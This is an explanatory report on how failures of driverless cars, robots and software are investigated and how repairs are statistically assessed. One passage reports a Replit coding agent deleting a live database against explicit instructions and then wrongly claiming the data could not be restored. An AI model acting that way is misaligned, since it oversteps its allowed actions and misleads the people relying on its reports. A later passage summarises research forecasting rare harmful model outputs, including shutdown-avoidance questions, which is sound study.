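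The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. In that situation, the software was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gently, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

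All of this can be explained without chance. If the log had recorded only "obstacle detected, 5.6 seconds", the investigators would have had reason to suspect slow brakes or a bad sensor. But they had every classification, so they could identify a software rule that Uber could change.

The records also contradicted the employee, who said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet registered no input from her near that time, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show during the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause.

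#### What the repair could show

Uber later reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. It kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it no longer waited a second before braking in an emergency. This is good evidence that the company had fixed the rules that mattered in this crash, but Uber ran the simulation itself and tested only one scene.

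Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path to test its cars' built-in emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because its radar and brake commands could conflict with those of Uber's system. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, engineers from the two companies removed the conflict, and Uber left Volvo's braking on.

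Uber's earlier driving had given little warning. Its test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months they had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The useful measure of exposure here, rather than trips, would be how often a car had met somebody crossing away from a marked crossing, and how often an employee had then taken over before the software could fail.

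#### Causes in the organisation

Fixing the software does not address the company's reasons for putting it on the road. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reviewed 48 public documents on the crash and sorted its causes into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, cultural and epistemic (to do with missing knowledge).

Many of the facts in these documents concern how Uber ran its road tests, not how the car classified objects. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two to one. It had no dedicated manager for road-test safety, and it did not require new software to pass a fixed set of closed-track tests before going onto public roads. Employees with a safety concern could not stop the testing. They regularly encountered people crossing outside marked crossings and were trained for this, but the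 software was not designed to account for it.

These findings may matter more for recurrence than the software rule, because a company with the same habits could correct that rule and then have a different fatal failure. But Macrae chose this crash partly because it was so thoroughly documented. A single case cannot show how many companies had the same weaknesses and no fatal crash, or how much each weakness added to the risk.

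### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously hurt.

In this case most of the public evidence comes from firms that Cruise paid. Cruise announced that it had hired the engineering consultants Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the media. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the resulting documents, notes that the public version of Exponent's 86-page analysis is redacted, so outsiders can read its main conclusions but cannot check all the analysis behind them.

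According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software mistook a frontal collision for one from the side. The car was designed to clear the road after a side collision, so it set off at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The software had also misjudged the car's position and did not register that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked her.

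The Cruise robotaxi stopped because of a technical fault, not because it had detected the pedestrian underneath. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars* explains, quoting Exponent, that her body caused the fault, which involved a wheel-speed sensor. Nobody had designed that as a safeguard. In a slightly different position she might not have caused the fault, and the taxi might have dragged her further.

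#### What regulators heard

Cruise (2024) sent California's utilities regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met officials on 3 October 2023. In those meetings, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging, but did not mention it. They expected officials to ask about it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of withholding the dragging.

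The law firm had unlimited access inside the company. It collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But it did not interview the regulators, and it could not establish conclusively which video the department had seen. Its report is strong evidence of who knew what, but does not help show whether the failure would happen again, because the firm left the assessment of the cars' safety to others.

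#### One in 10 million to 100 million miles

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates how often its collision software would again be involved in a collision that could seriously injure someone. Cruise arrived at an average of once every 10 million to 100 million miles after reviewing its past driving data and running extensive simulations, which took about three weeks. According to the filing, all 950 copies of the software had the defect, but the conditions that triggered it were rare.

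A public estimate of recurrence is unusual and useful, but this one covers a wide range. A fleet that drove 2 million miles a month would have such a collision every five months at one end of the range and every four years at the other. The higher rate might justify taking the cars off the road at once, while an operator might be tempted to accept the lower one.

The filing does not show how Cruise arrived at the range. An estimate of this kind normally multiplies two quantities:

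rate of dangerous failures = rate of triggering collisions × chance of a wrong response.

Suppose a pedestrian ends up low in front of a taxi once in 20 million miles, and the software responds wrongly half the time. The failure then happens once in 40 million miles. Simulation can help estimate how often the software responds wrongly, if the simulated collisions are realistic. The estimate of how often a pedestrian ends up in that position has to come from driving records, and it is very uncertain if those contain only one or two similar collisions. Cruise didn't give either rate or the number of miles it had searched, so nobody outside the company could recalculate the result.

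The estimate also applies to the old software, and the filing gives no new rate for the updated version. It states only that a car with the update would have stayed where it was on 2 October, which is the minimum a repair should achieve.

The recall dealt with what a car does after a collision. It also did not settle whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, a question NHTSA had opened an inquiry into after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

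### Explanations without published data

Few failures are investigated on this scale, and some never get an agreed cause. In 2023, IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, described *phantom braking*, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason, and called its cause a mystery. In May 2022, the agency had told Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about the problem in two Tesla models. Hundreds of complaints show that something is happening repeatedly, but they do not identify a mechanism. They also don't give a rate, because owners choose whether to complain and nobody has matched the complaints to miles driven.

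When a small robot is involved in an incident, the only public explanation often comes from its maker or operator. This was true of three incidents in 2026, which involved a restaurant robot in Cupertino, California; a humanoid that seized a dancer in Xi'an, China; and a delivery robot that was hit by a bus in Tallinn, Estonia. In each case, there was no published data that would let anyone else check the explanation.

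Such an explanation may be true, but several explanations usually fit the same video. A humanoid that grabs somebody may be following a stored routine in the wrong place, obeying a remote operator or reacting to a false sensor reading. The remedy is more space around the robot in the first case, better operator training in the second and a technical repair in the third. A log of commands and motor positions could distinguish these causes within minutes. The collision in Tallinn does not by itself show that the robot did anything wrong, because the bus driver may have been at fault.

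Police would also have to ask whether somebody meant the robot to behave as it did, since a hacked robot and a faulty one can make the same movement. Europol, the EU's police agency, raised the difficulty of telling intended from accidental robot behaviour in a foresight report that its Innovation Lab published on 8 December 2025. Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, summarises the report's wider warnings that unmanned systems are becoming more autonomous and more numerous, while the police have only a limited ability to counter their criminal use at scale. A foresight report offers informed expectations, not evidence of how often such cases occur. But the concern is sound, because an investigator who cannot rule out tampering cannot be sure that a software repair addresses the cause.

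The best-known case involving a software agent occurred at Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs for customers. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then generated a message saying that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be wrong. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would keep development databases separate from live ones.

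Most public information about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and the company's replies, and neither explains why the model issued that command on that occasion. The agent gave reasons when Lemkin asked, but it produced them afterwards, as with any such answer. Separating the databases is still a sensible remedy, for the same reason as the change to the A330. If the agent cannot reach the live data during development, it matters much less why it might try to delete them. The separation does not protect live data in tasks where the agent needs access to them.

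### Mechanisms, safeguards and rates

A good investigation can establish a mechanism, as the NTSB did with the discarded positions in Tempe. It can also identify a missing safeguard, often without knowing the whole mechanism. On the A330, engineers could stop false readings from moving the nose without knowing what produced them. For the delivery robot that crossed on red, the equivalent might be a separate device that locks the wheels at a kerb unless it receives a green signal directly from the traffic light. The lock would work whether the robot had misread the light or its program had hung, provided the lock did not share the fault.

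An investigation of one accident cannot establish how often a failure occurs. Investigators usually arrive because somebody was hurt, so they seldom see the failures that passed without notice. The data unit's failure in 2006, for example, would have remained an entry in a maintenance log if the aircraft had not pitched down two years later.

The figures for the A330 came from service records rather than from the accident itself. By April 2010 the data units had run for more than 128 million hours, with three known cases of the spikes, or about one per 43 million hours. The true rate could be higher. The ATSB found that airlines generally did not record which individual unit had caused a problem, and that manufacturers usually heard of a fault only when an airline sent the unit back. Restarting the unit cleared this fault, so airlines had little reason to return it. If restarts had cleared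 nine other, unrecognised cases, the true rate would have been four times as high.

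## How much trouble-free operation shows that a failure is gone

After a repair, the operator has to decide how long the system must run without trouble before anyone can conclude that the failure is gone. Suppose the delivery robot used to cross at one red light in every 1,000, on average, and the repair did nothing. If the encounters are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances at the next, the probability of *n* correct stops in a row is

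(1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the chance of failure at each red light. With *p* = 0.001, the robot would still get through 1,000 red lights without a failure 37 per cent of the time, and through 3,000 about 5 per cent of the time. A thousand clean encounters are therefore weak evidence that the repair worked.

### The rule of three

Engineers can also work backwards from a clean run to the highest plausible failure rate, usually taken as the rate at which a run of that length would have had only a 5 per cent chance of staying clean. The chance of *n* clean encounters, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so *np* must be about 3. This gives the *rule of three*: after *n* clean encounters, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the robot fails at fewer than one red light in 10,000,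 the operator needs about 30,000 clean encounters. At 99 per cent confidence, the upper limit is about 4.6/*n*.

The fifty correct stops at the kerb give an upper limit of about 6 per cent for the failure rate. If the robot meets 100 red lights a day, a rate just under that limit would put it in the road almost six times a day.

The clean run has to be about three times as long as the average gap between the old failures. After a single failure, that gap can only be estimated roughly. If the robot had met 100,000 red lights when it first failed, the obvious estimate is one failure in 100,000, so it would need 300,000 clean encounters. But one failure is compatible with a true rate between about one in 18,000 and one in 4 million. At Cruise's estimate of one serious collision in 10 million to 100 million miles, the clean run would have to be between 30 million and 300 million miles.

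Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below the limit. If a company makes 100 useless repairs to faults that each cause one failure in 1,000 encounters, about five will pass a test of 3,000 encounters, and the company may announce those five as successes.

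### Predicting the next clean period

Most people want to know the probability that the repair worked. An assessor can calculate this with Bayesian statistics, but must first state a *prior*, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible failure rates before the test. The simplest prior has two possibilities: the repair removed the failure completely, or it did nothing and the rate is still one in 1,000.

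| Belief beforehand that the repair worked | After 1,000 clean encounters | After 3,000 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 80% | 92% | 99% |

Engineers who reproduced the failure and saw the repair stop it might reasonably start out 80 per cent confident that the repair worked. If they only changed something plausible, without confirming that the change stopped the failure, they might start at 20 per cent, and after 1,000 clean encounters they should still think that the repair probably failed.

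Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean period is worth to somebody who starts with almost no knowledge. They gave every possible failure rate the same weight beforehand. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the weight of a rate λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ*t*₀), so high rates become implausible. Averaging the chance of survival over the rates that remain gives

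P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A device that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running for as long again without one. After 90 days without a failure, a robot has a 25 per cent chance of another 270 such days, a 50 per cent chance of another 90, and a 90 per cent chance of only another ten.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior is rather unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about a system, so they also calculated what an assessor would have to believe before testing to accept a very strong claim. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the test lasts only 1,000 hours. The assessor must put that chance at 46 per cent before the test for a failure-free result to raise the estimate to 50 per cent. Nearly all of the final confidence therefore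 comes from the prior.

### Very low failure rates

The same arithmetic shows that some requirements are impossible to check by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years.

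Butler and Finelli also examined *reliability growth models*, which use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 by the sixth bug. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Early repairs remove the faults that cause frequent failures, so the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear.

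Faster testing helps only some systems. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. The same is largely true of a robot that examines ten images a second, unless its engineers can run many simulated copies at once.

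Redundancy does not remove the difficulty either. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and a voting device accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But if two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system to be more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

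Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the clean-run calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

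Test drives before release therefore cannot establish the death rate. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough for a similar claim about injuries. A larger fleet of 3,000 cars would take about five months to drive 275 million miles under the same assumptions, provided that the company did not change the software in the meantime.

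Adding up the miles of many vehicles can miss failures that appear only after long continuous operation. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that any copy will run for two hours. For example, a million freshly started Patriot batteries would have shown almost no clock error.

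### Starting again after a repair

If the software fails during the test, engineers must decide how long the next test should be. Littlewood and Wright (1997) address this question in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, using the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers had to show with 99 per cent confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which requires 4,602 demands in a row without a failure. If it did fail, they would have to find and repair the fault, and one proposal was then to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test.

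Littlewood and Wright objected that this ignores the evidence from the failure. A failure early in the test suggests that the software is poor in general, and a company that repairs and retests often enough will eventually pass by luck. A program that fails on one demand in 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of passing each test, even if the repairs fix nothing. They therefore included the earlier failure when calculating how many further demands the repaired program should complete without failing.

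They did this for two kinds of requirement. One limits the failure rate, as the reactor's did. The other requires a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If there has been no failure, meeting this requirement also takes 4,602 demands.

| Demand on which the program failed | Further clean demands, for a limit on the failure rate | Further clean demands, for a prediction of the next 46 |
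|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

If the requirement is a limit on the failure rate, a failure late in the original test makes the next test shorter than the original, whereas if the requirement is a prediction of future performance, the next test is always longer. Littlewood and Wright preferred the prediction because users care about how the system will perform. They also warned against treating 99 per cent confidence in the limit as near certainty, because the limit does not restrict how bad the rate could be in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

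#### Repairs that change little or make things worse

The figures in the table do not assume that the repair made the device more reliable. Littlewood and Wright's reason was that nobody knows how much the repaired fault contributed to the overall failure rate, and it may have been very little. Littlewood and Strigini cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault makes almost no difference to the number of failures in the next year.

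In another respect, the table is too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the repair did no harm. A repair can add a fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. Airbus introduced the fault behind the Flight 72 accident while correcting an earlier problem. Littlewood and Strigini noted that in some large programs with a long history of repairs, a further repair eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Littlewood and Wright thought this possibility would be difficult to model and did not try.

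#### Whether the old record still counts

Daniels and Tudor hold that any change to the software restarts the count, unless somebody can justify why the earlier data remain valid. Suppose the robot met 100,000 red lights with one failure before the repair, and has met 3,000 since then without a failure. Using only the encounters since the repair, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is one in 1,000. Combining the two periods gives one failure in 103,000 encounters, and the limit is about one in 22,000.

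The second figure is valid only if the new version is no worse than the old one. Engineers may be able to show this for a one-line correction in ordinary code by tracing everything the line affects. They usually can't show it for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change the network's response to any image.

Zhao and colleagues developed a method for the cases in between. It treats the failure rates before and after the change as two unknowns, and the assessor states how confident they are that the rate has not risen. The more confident the assessor is, the more the old record counts. The method can also handle a move to a less demanding environment, such as quieter streets. The assessor's confidence has to come from knowledge of what changed, because the method does not provide it.

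### What conservative Bayesian inference requires

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 50 per cent chance that the software contains no relevant fault. The assessor then uses the result from the least favourable prior that agrees with those beliefs.

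In Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the stated belief is the probability *P* that the software has no fault that could cause a safety failure. The authors proved that, in the worst case, the remaining probability lies on a single failure rate *q*. After *n* clean demands, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ],

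and the assessor uses the value of *q* that makes this as small as possible.

The worst failure rate is neither very high nor very low. A fault that caused frequent failures would already have caused one, and a fault that almost never caused a failure would do little harm in the next period. With *P* at 50 per cent and a future period as long as the past one, the worst fault would cause about 0.9 failures per period on average. Even then, the chance of another period without failure is 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Littlewood and Strigini's near-ignorant observer. With *P* at 90 per cent, it is 97 per cent. As the forecast covers a longer period, the guaranteed chance of no failure falls back towards *P*.

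An assessor cannot get the same protection by guessing a high failure rate. If they assume that faulty software fails on every demand, a single success proves that it has no fault. A prior that seems pessimistic can therefore make the assessor dangerously overconfident in the software.

The belief in *P* needs evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo suggested using the record of similar products from the same organisation, or data on how many faults its checks usually catch. Both kinds of evidence are incomplete, because an earlier product may have faults that long service did not reveal, and the new product may differ from its predecessors in some way that matters. A high probability that a robot's neural network has no faults would be hard to defend.

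Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to driverless cars, which do fail. Their assessor states how probable it is that the car has reached an engineering goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also states the lowest rate that is physically plausible, which is above zero because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Some of the confidence that the car has met the goal could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and contains no machine learning, because engineers can check it by established methods. The delivery robot's equivalent would be a separate wheel lock, since it is more credible to claim that the lock has no faults than to claim the same of the vision software.

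Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the approach by working out worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation across collections of such problems. More mathematics of this kind makes the conclusion safer for a given set of beliefs, but the beliefs remain as hard to justify as before.

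### When failures come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that encounters are independent and have a constant chance of failure. Suppose instead that the robot meets 100 red lights a day and fails only on days with low sun. One day in ten has low sun, and on those days the robot fails at one red light in 100. The average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of 30 clean days, or 3,000 clean encounters, rises from 5 per cent to 14. To bring it back down to 5 per cent, the operator would need about 46 clean days.

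Statisticians call this *overdispersion*, meaning that the number of failures varies more from one period to the next than it would if every encounter had the same independent chance of failure. With a constant rate, the variance of the daily count would be about equal to its mean. Here the mean is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.19 because the failures bunch together on a few days. Operators can check their records for overdispersion before they rely on the rule of three, though they need a fair number of failures to measure it.

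If the low-sun days all fall in October and the operator tests the robot in June, clean encounters are no evidence that the failure is gone, however many there are. Daniels and Tudor give a similar example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. The rule of three would have put the failure rate below one in about 11,700 hours. Daniels and Tudor conclude that many software reliability models deserve no confidence. Another reading is that the engineers should have measured exposure in leap days rather than hours. The program had run on none, so the rule would have supported no claim about its failure rate.

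In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) describe several reasons why software failures cluster. Successive inputs are often alike, so a system that enters a difficult situation tends to stay in it. A first failure can corrupt stored data and cause more failures. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

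They also asked what happens if an assessor merely suspects that test results are linked. In their example, the assessor starts out 75 per cent confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000. As the system passes more tests without failing, the assessor's confidence rises at first but eventually falls.

Even a system that fails only once in 100,000 demands should have failed by the time it has completed several million. If it hasn't, it becomes more plausible that the tests are all succeeding for a shared reason that has little to do with reliability. For instance, they may be too easy, or the program that checks the results may be missing failures. After enough tests, a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they count against this explanation.

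If the software might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of falling. For an assessor who starts out 70 per cent confident that the software has no faults and 10 per cent confident that the test results are linked, the worst-case figure approaches 87.5 per cent, and more of the same tests cannot raise it above that. The assessor would do better to vary the tests, or to plant a known failure and see whether the checking program catches it.

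### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A count of failure-free trials does not show how close each one came to failing. Researchers can measure this in language models, because they can calculate the probability of a particular reply even when the model gives a different one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict how a model would behave across many more queries than they had tested.

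The researchers estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, then measure how the highest probability rises as the sample grows. Suppose the probability is at least 10⁻⁶ for the worst 1 per cent of queries and at least 10⁻⁴ for the worst 0.1 per cent. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the researchers assume it will shrink by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60.

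The justification comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the extreme tail of a distribution takes one of only three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

where *p* is the probability of the unwanted behaviour. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

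They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all now several generations old. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

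Across all settings, the forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method was more accurate when the probabilities were higher. In multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, the forecast of the highest probability was wrong by an average of 5 percentage points.

A forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which ten happen to be in the sample. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line applies. Above all, the method assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones, so it would mislead a developer whose users find a new purpose for the model or change their questions until something works. It would also miss a behaviour that depends on a particular phrase or date absent from the sample, because no tested query would come closer than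 any other to producing it. The experiments covered samples at most 1,000 times as large as the original, whereas companies handle billions of queries.

Developers can also search directly for inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find examples so rare that no user would ever encounter them, or may miss the behaviour because it covers the wrong inputs.

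Engineers could try the same idea on a robot if its software records a suitable score. Suppose the robot crosses when the lamp's green score exceeds 0.50. A month in which no red light scored above 0.10 is more reassuring than a month in which several reached 0.45, even though the robot never crossed on red in either. But Jones and colleagues tested only language models, so engineers would have to check the forecasts against the robot's own data.

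### Aiming the tests at the trigger

Engineers do not have to wait for the trigger to occur, because they can recreate it. Suppose low sun and a parked bus coincide at one red light in 500, and the robot then crosses half the time. It fails at one red light in 1,000 in ordinary service, but in half of all trials when engineers recreate the sun and the bus. If a repair had done nothing, the robot would have only a 3 per cent chance of stopping in five such trials in a row. Five successful trials are therefore stronger evidence that the repair worked than 3,000 ordinary encounters without a failure.

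Further trials can support a much stronger claim. After 300 trials without a failure, the rule of three limits the chance of failure under these conditions to 1 per cent. Since the conditions occur at one red light in 500, this trigger would cause at most one failure in 50,000 encounters. Ordinary operation would need about 150,000 encounters without a failure to support the same limit. The calculation depends on how often the trigger occurs, a figure that has to come from service records.

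Engineers would probably run most of these trials in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. For example, if the simulated sun never produces glare on the lens, a failure caused by glare would not appear in any number of trials.

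Targeted testing works only if engineers know what triggers the failure. If they recreate the bus but not the sun, the robot will stop every time whether or not the repair worked, just as the Therac-25 behaved normally for engineers who typed too slowly to trigger its fault. Making the test harder overall is not a dependable substitute. A mechanical engineer can overload a beam and infer that it will hold a normal weight, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software fails on particular combinations of events, not when a measurable stress gets too high, so a robot that copes with heavy traffic and rain may still cross on red on a quiet, sunny afternoon.

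Even with the right trigger, the trials test only one cause of the failure. The robot could still cross on red because its braking program hangs or because the repair added a fault, and only a long period of varied operation would be likely to expose those faults.

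## What fleet records show before and after a remedy

A company that runs thousands of identical machines can test a repair quickly. A single delivery robot that meets 100 red lights a day would need 300 days to complete the 30,000 failure-free encounters calculated earlier, but a fleet of 3,000 would need about two and a half hours. This works only if somebody counts the encounters and notices every failure, and public records of driverless cars seldom include the number of encounters or the number of failures.

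Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had two sequences of failures in which the same kind of unwanted action happened again after the company updated the software across its fleet. Waymo owns all the cars, so no private owner could have missed the update.

### Passing stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm, and other drivers must wait. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped bus. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency's opening notice, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus close to children who were getting off, turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm.

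Waymo explained the cause in a recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the existing feature began to cause the failure: a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road.

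The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove past its stop arm. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a fine. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. They installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and of no collisions. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. A software recall can be largely a legal formality, and here every car already had the update.

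The violations continued, and by early January 2026 the Austin school district in Texas had counted 20 since the start of the school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). According to CBT News, the district said Waymo had refused to stop operating near schools, and Waymo did not explain why. Schools in Atlanta recorded another six.

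On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. The agency wrote that "a majority of the incidents" it had identified came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025. It is also investigating what caused these later incidents. The query was still open on 2 December.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a detailed public account of one of the later incidents. Its findings are preliminary but based on video.

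At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker, who advises driverless cars from a distance. While the car waited for an answer, a fourth car passed the bus. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

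The car had stopped correctly and stayed where it was until a worker gave it wrong information. Going by the public account, the November repair may have worked on this occasion. The NTSB has not explained why the worker's answer was wrong. Possible causes include a blurred picture, a badly placed camera and haste. Each would call for a different remedy, and none would involve the part of the software that Waymo had corrected.

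Remote assistance is supposed to be a safeguard for cases that are hard for the software, but here it overrode a safe action. A person who confirms a "No" can do more damage than one who doesn't reply, because without a reply the car would presumably have kept waiting. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything its software has scored as a possible school bus, though this would cause some needless delays.

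In a letter sent on 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked what remote workers did around school buses and what criteria determined when they could let a car proceed. The incident in Austin happened less than six weeks later.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

The second sequence took place on freeways, where Waymo had offered driverless rides in California only since November 2025. It involved several rounds of changes within seven months.

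| Dates in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted it again, then updated the software from 16 to 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the operating domain on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Added further limits on 10 and 11 November, then suspended freeway service |

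NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first 13 entries. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo said this may have happened because the software put avoiding another hazard ahead of staying out of the roadworks, or because it did not recognise the roadworks.

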